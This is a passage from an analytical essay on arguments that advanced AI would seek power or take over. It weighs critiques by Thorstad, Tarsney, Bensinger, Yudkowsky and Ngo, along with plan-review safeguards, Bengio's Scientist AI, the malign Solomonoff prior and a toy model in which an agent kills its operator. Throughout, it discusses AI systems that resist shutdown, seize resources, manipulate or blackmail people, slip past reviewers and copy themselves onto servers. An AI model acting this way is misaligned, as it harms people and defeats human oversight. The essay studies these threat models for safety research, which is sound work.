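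Thorstad accepts that training produces errors and that some will escape detection. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, was rewarded based on the height of the top of the red brick, and it learned to stand the red brick on its end. A third learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new places until it had destroyed the forest. He thinks none of these errors is nearly as large as the takeover argument requires. Many come from very simple systems, and more capable systems learn from a much wider range of situations.

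The best reply is that a small mistake in training can leave out something very important. The tomato agent's reward omitted only the condition of the tomatoes it couldn't see. If an AI's goal omits people's control over their future, the AI gives that control no weight at all. Wider training may not correct this, because developers can't give an AI real opportunities to take over and then penalize it for using them. They have to rely on good behaviour in safer situations carrying over to real opportunities. This reply shows how a serious fault could arise, but Thorstad is right that it doesn't show how often one would.

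### Can the theorems close the gap?

Thorstad objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, establish a different premise from the one the argument needs. An AI trying to disempower humanity would probably resist being switched off, but this helps to explain how it might succeed, not why it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

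A defender can partly fill this gap. People control the switch, so an AI that wants to be certain of staying on has a reason to take that control from them. But it could also stay on by being useful, and which it prefers again depends on c and p.

For a different objection, suppose we replace "off" in the hub world with an entrance to Dreamland, an imaginary place with 100 harmless final states, in all of which the AI counts sheep forever. The hub still leads to only three final states, so if we shuffle rewards among all 103, entering Dreamland is the best choice for about 97 per cent of goals. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If AI systems would choose Dreamland, there is an easy way to make them safe. If they would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states doesn't settle what they would choose, and it no longer matters that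 shutdown is only one state.

Defenders can escape the dilemma by counting only differences that matter to the AI's goal. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease would treat all of Dreamland as one outcome, in which it does nothing further about the disease. Shutdown would be equally useless for that goal, while staying active would let the AI try many possible cures. This assumes something about the goal, as Thorstad says defenders must, but the assumption is reasonable for systems that people build to get things done in the world.

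Thorstad also argues that shuffled goals reveal little about a real agent, which acts on the goals it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we added blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most shuffled versions of his values would favour a crime. He would be no more likely to commit one, and he denies that he could easily have had those other values. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), makes the related point that the theorems ignore the choices of designers, who are trying to produce good goals.

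The example of training that favours "off" nine times in ten showed that both points are correct. But the old lady example assumes that an AI would acquire decent values about as reliably as a person with a decent upbringing, and the dispute is about how difficult alignment is.

The working paper applies the same criticism to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In their model, someone has to choose a number for how much the AI cares about the region where humans live. Thorstad points out that designers could make this number large, and the AI would then move resources into that region. He also suggests having the AI estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by that probability. If a takeover is worth 1 and the probability is 1 per cent, the takeover counts for only 0.01, and almost any cooperative plan is better.

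This would work if designers could write the rule into the AI and trust the AI's estimates. But they mostly shape modern systems through training and then have to find out what the systems have learned. The Bit Universe also contained agents that cared about the human region and still rearranged it in ways its inhabitants wouldn't want. Thorstad replies that the theorems don't show an AI's preferences would be so independent of human ones. He is right, so the threat in the model depends on a separate argument about what AI systems will want.

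### When almost absolute power is available

Tarsney defends a limited form of convergence with fewer assumptions about goals. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a set of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. We don't know the agent's goal, so we treat all outcomes alike and rule out no pattern of preferences except complete indifference. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the agent's attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated.

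On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. Money or computing power might extend the range in every direction, by improving the agent's chances at anything it attempts. In that case, the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and it will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

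Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can both compare every pair of positions and predict which of the two an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, should rule out the bad one, for an expected value of 1, compared with 11/12 from the other ability. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, should raise the chance of the good one, for an expected value of 1/4, compared with 1/9. We can't say which ability gives more useful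 power until we know something about the agent's goal.

This problem doesn't arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and almost absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to agents with a good chance of gaining such power than to agents in a world like the present one, where many compete and even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to it.

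Power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, as in the takeover argument.

The decision rule shows why prediction improves as success becomes more certain. Suppose the goals that training might produce have values of c spread evenly between 0 and 1. A takeover attempt is worthwhile for 30 per cent of these goals if the chance of success is 30 per cent, and for 99 per cent of them if it is 99 per cent. Now suppose developers do much better, so that nine goals in ten have a c spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and the rest have a c spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the attempt is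 worthwhile for only about 3 per cent of goals, but with a 99 per cent chance, it is still worthwhile for 91 per cent.

If training also gives the AI an aversion to the means worth 0.2, the 91 per cent falls to about 9 per cent. But Carlsmith notes that the classic argument imagines an AI with so many ways to take over that it can find one its aversions don't cover, in which case the aversion would offer no protection.

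## Does the danger lie in the AI agent or in the plan?

Comparing c with p only makes sense for an agent, meaning an AI that has a goal and weighs a takeover against its alternatives. Rob Bensinger thinks the danger lies in the plans that achieve very hard things, rather than in the agent. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in April 2023 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded), he called it a common misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about "agents" or self-awareness.

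If the danger lies in agents, developers could avoid most of it by building AI systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. But if it lies in plans, such a system could still give people a plan that kills them.

### A random plan that works

A plan, as Bensinger uses the word, is a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard to reach. He counts thoughts and text outputs as actions. His argument is a thought experiment:

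1. Take every plan that anyone could write in some formal language, and give shorter plans more weight. This is a length-weighted distribution.
2. Draw one plan from it at random.
3. Learn a single fact about the plan, which is that carrying it out would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability. Bensinger's example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as software at high speed.
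4. Press a button that carries out the plan.

Bensinger concludes that pressing the button would very probably kill everyone. He doesn't think this is true of every plan that works, only of the vast majority, and he gives three reasons:

- Emulating a brain is so hard that success usually takes a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost regardless of what it is for.
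- Human bodies are resources, and so are the food, water, air and sunlight that people need. People are also a threat to the plan, because they could build a rival superintelligent AI that carries out a different one.

Nearly all random plans are gibberish, so the result depends mostly on the third step, which discards every plan that fails. Suppose that only 1 per cent of plans seize resources from people, and that one in a million of those plans would work, compared with one in a billion of the others. About 91 per cent of the plans that work would then seize resources. If seizing resources made a plan only ten times as likely to work, instead of a thousand times, the share would be about 9 per cent. Bensinger gives no figure for this multiplier. It is presumably close to 1 for making a cup of tea, and he has to assume that it is very large for emulating a brain.

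None of this involves a motive. Bensinger thinks the conclusion seems strange because the impressive plans we know come from other people, who share most of our values and ways of thinking. A human team looking for a cure doesn't need a rule against poisoning a city. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether a trained AI's plans would resemble random ones, or whether the plan is lethal only because following it means building a powerful AI.

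### The outcome pump

The idea that a search can be dangerous without a mind behind it is older. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an "outcome pump", a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99 per cent when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent when it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

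In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother can't get out of a burning building. He shows the pump her photograph and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a "regret button" that makes a reset almost certain in any future where someone presses it, but a burning beam falls on the user as he reaches for the button.

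The beam stops the user from pressing the button, much as the chess robot guards its switch to avoid being turned off. Unlike the robot, the pump has no goal or model of itself. It only filters futures, and it filters out most of those in which the user presses the button.

Yudkowsky himself used the example to show that human values are complicated and that a wish is unsafe if it leaves any of them out. He added a note in 2024 saying that the example is not about an AI, and that his point concerns what an AI would need to value, not what it could understand.

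One critic of the story points out that the pump favours outcomes that were already fairly likely, so it need not behave like a malicious genie. The result depends on the wish. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance that a firefighter would carry the mother out, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an explosion would throw her out. If the user asks only for her to be outside, the firefighter is 100 times as likely as the explosion. Now suppose he makes a reset less likely the farther away she ends up, with a 99.9999 per cent chance of a reset at the firefighter's 20 metres and a 99 per cent chance at the explosion's 100 metres. The explosion is then 100 times as likely as the firefighter.

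A modest wish can be fairly safe when ordinary events, such as a firefighter arriving, would often bring about what was wished for. Bensinger's example is different because nothing people already do produces fast whole-brain emulation, so every plan that works is unusual.

### Is the search itself dangerous?

In written conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI in a dispute with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less "agentic", meaning roughly that they have fewer large-scale motivations and pursue them less over long periods. He pointed out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He then described a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan for reaching the goal. It reasons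 about consequences, but it does not choose what to write in order to affect the world.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a system makes sense and would be somewhat safer. But he said that if someone enters the real world as the hypothetical situation, the system becomes the dangerous planner that Ngo wanted to avoid, without gaining any new desire. He also asked what difference it makes who carries out the plan. If an AI designs a harmful nanomachine, a laboratory will make the same thing whether the AI sends it the DNA sequence or a person retypes the sequence in an email.

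Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the engineering problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He expected training to produce both abilities by default, just as a program that learns to drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones. He said that nobody knew how to separate them and that there might not be time to find out, though he didn't say it was impossible.

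Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) tries to explain what Yudkowsky meant, through a partly fictional dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The Wentworth character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people, because a search for effective plans takes little text to specify, while human values take a great deal. (If each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight, a safeguard that takes 20 digits to write makes the plan about a million times less likely.) No agent has chosen a plan at this point, so he concludes that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search and that people are wrong to place it in the AI that decides.

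Ngo answered by replacing "cure cancer" with "beat a chess grandmaster". The argument then has the same structure but a false conclusion, because chess programs do this safely. He thought it also failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and probably for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. But the argument gives no way to tell whether it holds for curing cancer.

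Other readers suggested that the danger grows as tasks get harder and involve the real world more. One admitted that nobody knows the threshold for danger, but thought that building a company in a competitive industry was clearly above it, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general. Ngo asked why the danger should start there rather than with tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

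I find no answer to this in Bensinger's argument either, which applies only to goals that are "sufficiently" hard.

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is evidence for Ngo's side. It solved a very hard scientific problem without being generally intelligent, and Yudkowsky said he could not have predicted that. He doubted that designing nanomachines would be the same kind of problem, but agreed that if it were, people might be able to design them just as safely.

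### What the two sides expect

Ngo also objected to Bensinger's argument itself, in reply to an earlier version on Twitter. He said that agents that try to achieve goals are his core worry, so it is false to call this a misconception. Another reader defended Bensinger, saying that instrumental convergence is a property of problems and that newcomers often mistakenly treat it as a property of agents.

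Both views could be right, because they explain different things. The structure of a hard problem may explain why so many of the plans that solve it are dangerous. But a plan does no harm until someone carries it out, and a capable agent can choose a plan, act on it and change it when people resist, without asking permission. The two sides still disagree about how much safer people would be if they had the same planning ability without the agent.

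| AI system | If agents are the main danger | If hard plans are the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice on an easy task | Safe | Safe |
| Gives advice on an extremely hard task | Much safer than an agent with the same abilities | Nearly as dangerous as an agent, if people follow the advice |
| Misaligned agent working on an easy task | Dangerous if it has goals beyond the task | Dangerous if its own goal is hard to achieve |

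Where someone thinks the danger lies also affects which warning signs they would look for. Someone who worries mainly about agents would check whether a system keeps pursuing a goal over long periods and across different tasks, while someone who worries mainly about plans would check how hard a problem the system can solve and how widely it searches for solutions.

### An AI that only gives advice

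The second row of the table describes a plan recommender, an AI that proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. It is a little like a caged lion, which is still dangerous but can't hurt visitors while the bars hold. The people who decide whether to follow the AI's advice serve as the bars.

A reader of Raemon's post used chess to show how the bars might fail. Nobody could write out a full plan for beating a grandmaster, because it would need a reply to every possible move. A more practical plan is to make one move, see what the opponent does, and ask the AI again. Suppose the AI looks for the advice most likely to lead to a win, and takes into account everything that could go wrong, including the user having a heart attack. Its best advice might be to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and then come back for more advice. The grandmaster would realize that the user knows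 about his affair, and would lose on purpose.

The user has only asked a question. But if he keeps asking, the AI in effect controls a long series of actions, and he could approve each one without seeing their combined effect.

Asking for one move at a time isn't dangerous in itself, since people already do this with chess programs. Those programs search only through board positions, so they can't find the question about Madrid. The example only works if the AI also searches through facts about people. Ngo accepted that a more agentic system would win more reliably, but pointed out that a less agentic one can still play extremely well. So training an AI to play well need not produce one that blackmails grandmasters.

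### Can people check the plans first?

One might object that science already works like this. Researchers propose far more drugs than doctors prescribe, and other people test them first. An AI would just make proposals faster.

This is a good objection when the test doesn't depend on understanding the proposal. A clinical trial can show that a drug harms patients even if nobody knows how the drug works. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, however strange the proof is. Yudkowsky himself thought that if a machine-readable proof of one very hard theorem could save the world, there would be a plausible way to build an AI that found it safely.

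Raemon's dialogue gives two replies. Reviewers may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and they may have to read an enormous number before they find a good one. The Wentworth character suspects that people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

The share of plans that are safe matters a lot. Suppose reviewers approve every safe plan and mistakenly approve 1 per cent of the dangerous ones. If half of the plans are safe, then 99 per cent of the approved plans are safe. If only one plan in a thousand is safe, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. To bring it back to 99 per cent, the reviewers could approve no more than about one in every 100,000 dangerous plans.

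Even this assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are random. If developers train the AI to produce plans that reviewers approve, they reward good plans but also plans whose faults the reviewers can't see. The more capable the AI is, the more such plans it can find. Reviewers may also feel pressure to approve a plan, because patients die during the review and a competitor may have a similar AI.

Reviewing the finished plan also can't prevent an AI from breaking out of its restrictions while it is still working on the plan. A reader of the 2021 conversations distinguished this risk from the risk that the AI hands over a booby-trapped plan.

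Reviewing an AI's plan helps most when people can try the plan on a small scale, measure the results and undo any damage. It also helps when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Review helps much less if the plan is a design for a machine that copies itself and the design relies on science that only the AI understands. Reviewers can't predict what the machine will do, and the first full test might be irreversible.

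### Asking what a person would do

A reader of Bensinger's post proposed asking an AI to predict how a human would do a task, and then following that plan. The plans humans would use are a very different set from all the plans that work, so Bensinger would need a separate argument that the human plans are dangerous. In a similar proposal, the user gives a future language model the title page of an alignment textbook by Yudkowsky, dated March 2067, and the model writes out its prediction of the book's contents.

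The most useful tasks are ones that people can't yet do. If a user asks an AI to predict how a human team would emulate a brain this year, the accurate answer is that the team would fail. The user has to ask instead what people would do with much more time or better tools, and the AI has no real examples of that to learn from.

Bensinger adds that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't need to be a cloud. If imitation became good enough to produce something like whole-brain emulation, he would expect the imitator to be a complicated and alien optimizer, meaning a system that searches for options that score well by some criterion. But he doesn't show that such an optimizer would give false predictions. The proposal seems most promising for work that people could do, but only slowly. An accurate prediction of forty years of ordinary research might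 be far ahead of current science, even though people could have taken every step themselves.

### Scientist AI

The best-known current proposal for a powerful AI without goals comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that companies are taking catastrophic risks by building general-purpose agents. They propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a foundation for safe superintelligence.

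Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the core idea as a change in training. Developers now train AI systems to predict what a human would say, or to give answers that people rate highly. Under Bengio's proposal, they would train the system to model what is true. Bengio believes developers could keep almost all their current techniques and data, and he has been developing mathematical proofs to support his claims about safety.

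This would remove one of the main problems with a plan recommender. An AI trained for approval can do better by influencing its reviewers, whereas the truth of most statements doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to them. (One exception is a forecast of a bank failure that causes a run on the bank.) An honest predictor could also help reviewers by predicting a plan's effects when they can't work them out themselves. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) suggests using non-agentic systems to monitor agents and act as guardrails. For example, the predictor could estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and a separate rule could block the action if the chance is too high.

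Critics reply that the line between agents and non-agents is less sharp than this suggests. Someone could write a short program that lists a million plans, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to succeed, and carries out the one with the highest score. The predictor still has no goal, but the combined system searches for plans that work, and Bensinger's argument would apply to the plan it selects. The program could also check plans for harm, but then its author faces the same problem as the owner of the outcome pump. For example, a program that rejects plans predicted to kill anyone within a year could still choose one that kills people in the second year.

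A defender of the proposal accepted that people could build an agent out of an honest predictor, but thought that asking the predictor for plans was much less worrying than connecting it to the world in a continuous loop. This seems right, since a person who receives a plan can still refuse to carry it out. But companies have strong reasons to build the loop. According to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was until recently that people want agents, and Bengio has now extended the design to address that objection.

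If the extended design works, its safety will depend on whether the predictor is honest and whether people ask it the right questions. Those questions are especially hard to choose when a plan's main step is to build and run another AI, because the harm then depends on everything the new AI does.

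## Is the plan dangerous only because it tells someone to build an AI?

In Bensinger's thought experiment, someone draws a random plan, learns only that it would achieve fast whole-brain emulation, and presses a button to carry it out. One commenter on his MIRI essay agreed that this would be a disaster, but for a different reason: they expected most such plans to amount to "run this sketchy python program on your cluster, then do what it says", where the program turns out to be an extremely intelligent and alien AI.

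The argument looks circular if the plans are deadly only because they create a dangerous AI. Bensinger offers it to people who wonder why advanced AI would be dangerous, and he asks them to think about plans instead of AIs. To accept that the plans are deadly, these readers would already have to believe that such an AI would be dangerous. The commenter later added that the argument might not seem circular to people with other views.

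### The exchange with Bensinger

The commenter also objected that the thought experiment assumes the plan works, whatever technology it has to develop on the way, so a plan could include a whole programme of AI research that we assume succeeds. The commenter also thought that short programs are too strange to tell us much about how AI will go in practice. Even among programs that run on today's hardware, the shortest one that does a given task would probably be disastrous.

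Bensinger replied that building an AI only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world, and doesn't make his argument circular. He saw the core problem as the fact that most short random plans that succeed at hard enough tasks kill us, whether or not they do it by building an AI, or an AI that builds an AI, and so on. He thought it would be interesting and possibly useful to know whether the plans work this way, but he didn't think it was the crux, and he asked what feature of short programs would explain the danger better.

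He also preferred to talk about sequences of actions because this makes it clearer why a plan recommender could be dangerous even though it leaves people to carry out its plans.

The two also disagreed about how bad the result would be. The commenter expected a takeover but didn't think it would necessarily kill everyone, because an AI might trade with people or have some ordinary morality. The commenter added that nobody should depend on this, a warning Bensinger welcomed.

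Their disagreement matters to anyone who checks an AI's plans. If the commenter is right, reviewers could avoid most of the danger by refusing every plan that involves building or running a new AI, which is a much easier rule to apply than refusing every plan that would have terrible effects.

### Why short plans would tend to build AIs

The commenter's guess about the plans follows from how the thought experiment weights them. Under the usual rule, a plan L bits (binary digits) long has a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight.

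Suppose a 10,000-bit plan contains a program that searches for ways to do the task, and an instruction to run it and follow its output. Another plan spells out every design and procedure in 1,000,000 bits. The short plan has 2^990,000 times the weight of the long one, a number with about 298,000 digits. These lengths are made up, but a search procedure can be much simpler than the things it finds.

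This comparison covers only one plan of each kind, but the chance of drawing a given kind depends on the total weight of all its plans. It would take 2^990,000 working plans of a million bits to match the single short plan. That many could exist, since there are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length. If only 10,000 bits of the long plan had to be right and the other 990,000 could be anything, there would be exactly 2^990,000 versions of it, and a random draw would be as likely to pick one of them as to pick the short plan.

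So the important quantity is how many bits a plan has to get right, not how many it contains. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly weights hypotheses by the probability of drawing them at random rather than by the length of their shortest description.

One wrong measurement in a plan that spells out a brain emulator could ruin the machine, whereas a plan that includes a search can leave those details for the AI to find. The commenter therefore has a good case that most of the weight belongs to plans that build something like an AI, although nobody knows how long the shortest plan of either kind would be.

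A plan's length also depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes the same dependence as a well-known problem for predictions that weight hypotheses by simplicity. In a language with a single word for "build a brain emulator", the shortest plan would be one word long and might not involve an AI. Bensinger rules out such languages by considering only those that already exist. Translation also limits how much the choice of language can matter. If a translator between two languages fits in 5,000 bits, switching languages could reverse a 3,000-bit difference in length between two plans, but not a 990,000-bit difference.

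### Do the harmful steps make a plan too long?

Another commenter on the MIRI essay doubted that deadly plans would dominate, because a plan that seizes the world's resources may be more likely to work but may also be longer.

Suppose the instructions for seizing resources add 30 bits to a plan, which makes the plan about a billion times less likely to come up in a random draw. Among the plans that work, those with the instructions will outnumber those without them only if the instructions make success more than a billion times as likely. In general, a step that takes b bits has to make success more than 2^b times as likely.

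Thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text, and full instructions for taking over the world would be vastly longer. But a plan that builds an AI doesn't have to include those instructions. If the AI is capable enough and pursues a goal, it can work out that more resources would help. The AI-building step can therefore make a short plan deadly, so it matters more than Bensinger's reply suggests, at least when plans are drawn in a way that favours short ones.

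### "Malign" short programs

The word "malign", which the commenter applied to the space of short programs, comes from a separate argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2016 blog post. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument in more detail.

It concerns the Solomonoff prior, a method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The method gives every program a weight, with shorter programs getting more. The probability of a string of symbols is the total weight of all the programs that print it. Someone who has seen 0101 can predict the next digit by comparing the totals for 01010 and 01011.

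Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show how the shortest program can do its task in an odd way. Python^10 ignores every letter that the programmer doesn't type ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks, so a program with 1,000 letters would need 10,000. But ordinary Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. A python^10 programmer can type each of the four letters of "exec" ten times and then put the original 1,000 letters in quotation marks. The shortest program for nearly any task uses this trick, and so avoids any safety features that python^10 has and Python lacks. The plan "Run this program and do what it says" uses a similar trick.

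Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person's surroundings. Another might simulate the whole universe from the beginning. That program could be shorter, because the universe started out simpler than the Earth is now, and the prior doesn't penalize it for taking longer to run. A third might simulate a different universe with simpler laws, where intelligent beings have evolved and are simulating ours.

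Those beings could realize that someone in our universe uses the prior for important decisions. They could predict accurately until such a decision came up, then give whatever answer would benefit them. Xu guesses that specifying a universe that produces such beings takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so specifying the beings' universe would add little to the length of a program that fits those observations.

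One objection is that a program that predicts well and then deceives us must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu answers that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because the beings it simulates come up with the idea themselves. Similarly, an AI can make a plan deadly without making it longer, because the AI can work out the harmful steps itself.

The argument is still controversial. A later criticism, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, led to a debate about how much computing power the beings would need. They would have to understand the prior well enough to influence it, with less computing power than using the prior takes. One reply was that such gaps are very common, since some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others.

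In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth began to take the argument more seriously, though he still had many reservations. He pointed out that the idealized predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, which might leave it open to attack. A commenter remained unconvinced and noted that any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.

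Xu's argument relies on instrumental convergence to claim that the beings would spread and gain influence, and it also makes a claim about which programs are short. But it needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence us, while Bensinger's argument needs most plans for a hard task to be dangerous. Xu's argument also applies to a task as easy as guessing what someone will type. So a person who finds the story about other universes absurd can still accept Bensinger's argument, and the story, even if true, doesn't show that seizing resources helps with most plans.

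### Removing the AI from the plan

We can test whether the danger depends on building an AI by discarding every plan that creates a new optimizer and checking whether most of the remaining plans are dangerous. This test doesn't work for Bensinger's example of building an emulated brain, because an emulated brain also searches among options. Every successful plan would therefore create a new optimizer, and none would remain to check.

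A better example is building a telescope mirror 1,000 kilometres wide in space. Also, we should discard only systems that search among actions in the world at large. Otherwise we would have to discard any plan in which an engineer uses software to find the best shape for a bracket.

Some of the remaining plans are complete scripts that list every action in advance. There is good reason to expect these to be dangerous, because a script can't respond to surprises. People are unpredictable, so a script that removed everyone who could interfere would have a better chance of finishing the mirror. But removing everyone is also very hard to script, since the script has to account for how people would fight back. If the steps for removing people have 50,000 bits that must be right, they have to save more than 50,000 bits elsewhere in the plan.

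Other plans would rely on people. A plan might persuade governments to pay for the mirror and give engineers the few ideas they couldn't have found on their own. People are optimizers, but the plan doesn't create them. They can fill in missing details, so the plan can be shorter, and they will refuse steps they can see would kill them. Some of these plans might still deceive people or have terrible side effects that nobody foresees. But as a group they seem much less dangerous than the scripts, and they may well have more weight.

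Another commenter on the MIRI essay pointed out that humans have carried out many plans and none has killed everyone. The scientists who built the atomic bomb checked first that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The commenter expected that humans working with slightly superhuman AIs, under the usual scientific reviews, would not be much more dangerous than science has already been. This record is some evidence about plans that rely on people, but it is limited because none of those plans achieved anything as hard as the mirror, and if one had killed everyone, we wouldn't be here to observe it.

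If most of the AI-free plans are dangerous, Bensinger is right that the AI-building step is a detail. Reviewers who refused every plan to build an AI would still approve many plans that could kill them. If few of the AI-free plans are dangerous, refusing every plan to build an AI would protect people very well. The thought experiment would then be a roundabout way of saying that a randomly chosen powerful AI is dangerous, which would need the usual argument about goals to support it.

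Nobody has worked out whether most plans that don't involve building an AI are deadly. The plans that rely on people make it harder to believe that most are. Bensinger told the commenter that a dangerous plan is still dangerous when people help carry it out, but he didn't estimate how many of the plans that rely on people would be dangerous.

### The last AI in the chain

Even if every deadly plan works by building an AI, we can still ask why that AI is deadly. It could be deadly because it builds another AI, but this can't go on forever. If every AI only built the next one, no plan would ever achieve its goal, such as getting someone a mirror. The last AI has to act in the world in some other way, and we can't explain why those actions are dangerous by saying that it builds an AI.

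Bensinger would attribute the danger to the task, since a huge mirror takes a lot of material and people might get in the way. But the last AI's own goal could also explain it. A random program that gets a mirror built may be pursuing something else, with the mirror as a by-product, and may keep gathering resources long after the mirror is finished. In that case, the ordinary argument about misaligned agents applies. So Bensinger is right that AI-building can't be the ultimate source of the danger, but it doesn't follow that the task is the source.

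The AI-building step might also matter because an AI can watch what people do and change its approach when they resist. A script could have the same use for the world's resources, but an AI might succeed where the script would fail.

### A deadly plan with no AI-building step

*The murderous shortcut* (2024) describes a toy model in which a plan can be deadly without building an AI. An AI agent has to build a tower of N Lego bricks next to a human operator. At each step it takes one of four actions at random:

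- It places a normal brick, with probability 1/4.
- It places a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4.
- It presses a button that kills the operator, and also places a normal brick, with probability p.
- It does nothing, with the remaining probability, which is almost 1/2.

Safety training has reduced p to 10^−20. Other training guarantees that the agent finishes the tower, which the model represents by excluding every sequence of actions that fails. Bensinger likewise assumes that the plan works. The agent is similar to a "quantilizer", which *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes as an AI that chooses at random from a few of the most effective actions instead of always taking the best one.

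In one version of the game, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, so killing the operator brings no lasting benefit. The chance that a tower of N bricks was finished without a murder is 1/(1 + 2p)^N, and murder becomes more likely than not only at about 3.5 × 10^19 bricks.

In the other version, the operator is clumsy and will knock over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. While the operator is alive, the agent has to place a normal brick at every step, which happens with probability 1/4. After the operator's death, either kind of brick will do, so the probability of success at each later step doubles to about 1/2. The odds that a finished tower involved a murder are therefore roughly 4p × 2^N to 1.

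| Bricks in the finished tower | Chance that the agent killed the operator |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 60 | 4 per cent |
| 65 | 60 per cent |
| 70 | 98 per cent |
| 75 | 99.9 per cent |

To keep the operator safe while a tower of 1,000 bricks is built, training would have to reduce p to about 2^−1000, which the post calls impossible.

The game also helps answer the objection that harmful steps make a plan too long. Pressing the button instead of placing a normal brick makes a sequence about 2^64 times less likely, just as adding 64 bits to a plan would. But each later brick makes up for one of those bits. So a harmful step can be very unlikely and still appear in most successful plans if it keeps helping for long enough.

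The result also holds for a less clumsy operator. If each wobbly brick had only a one in ten chance of making the operator knock over the tower, murder would become more likely than not at about 826 bricks instead of 65. The post finds a similar result when the agent can press the button only on its first turn, and also when it has to solve a maze in which murder opens a route half as long.

An older example, *Toy model convergent instrumental goals*, also includes a killing but no AI-building. One agent's goal is to have exactly one box pushed into a square, while another gets a reward for every box. The second agent runs over the first so that it can keep pushing boxes. Its goal explains the killing, whereas the agent in the Lego game acts at random, and murders become common among the finished towers only because we ignore the towers that fell.

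But the Lego game makes murder unrealistically useful. Murder takes one press of a button, nobody resists or investigates, and every later step becomes easier. In reality, murdering a colleague would probably make the tower harder to finish. The post acknowledges that the model leaves out human oversight, the shape of the AI's goals and how the AI chooses among plans, and calls the result mostly interesting rather than directly concerning.

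The post's example of a real action that might have the same lasting effect is an AI copying itself onto 1,000 servers. Running more AIs could therefore be one of the steps that instrumental convergence favours, which would make it an example of the danger Bensinger describes rather than a competing explanation.

### How much of the argument is circular?

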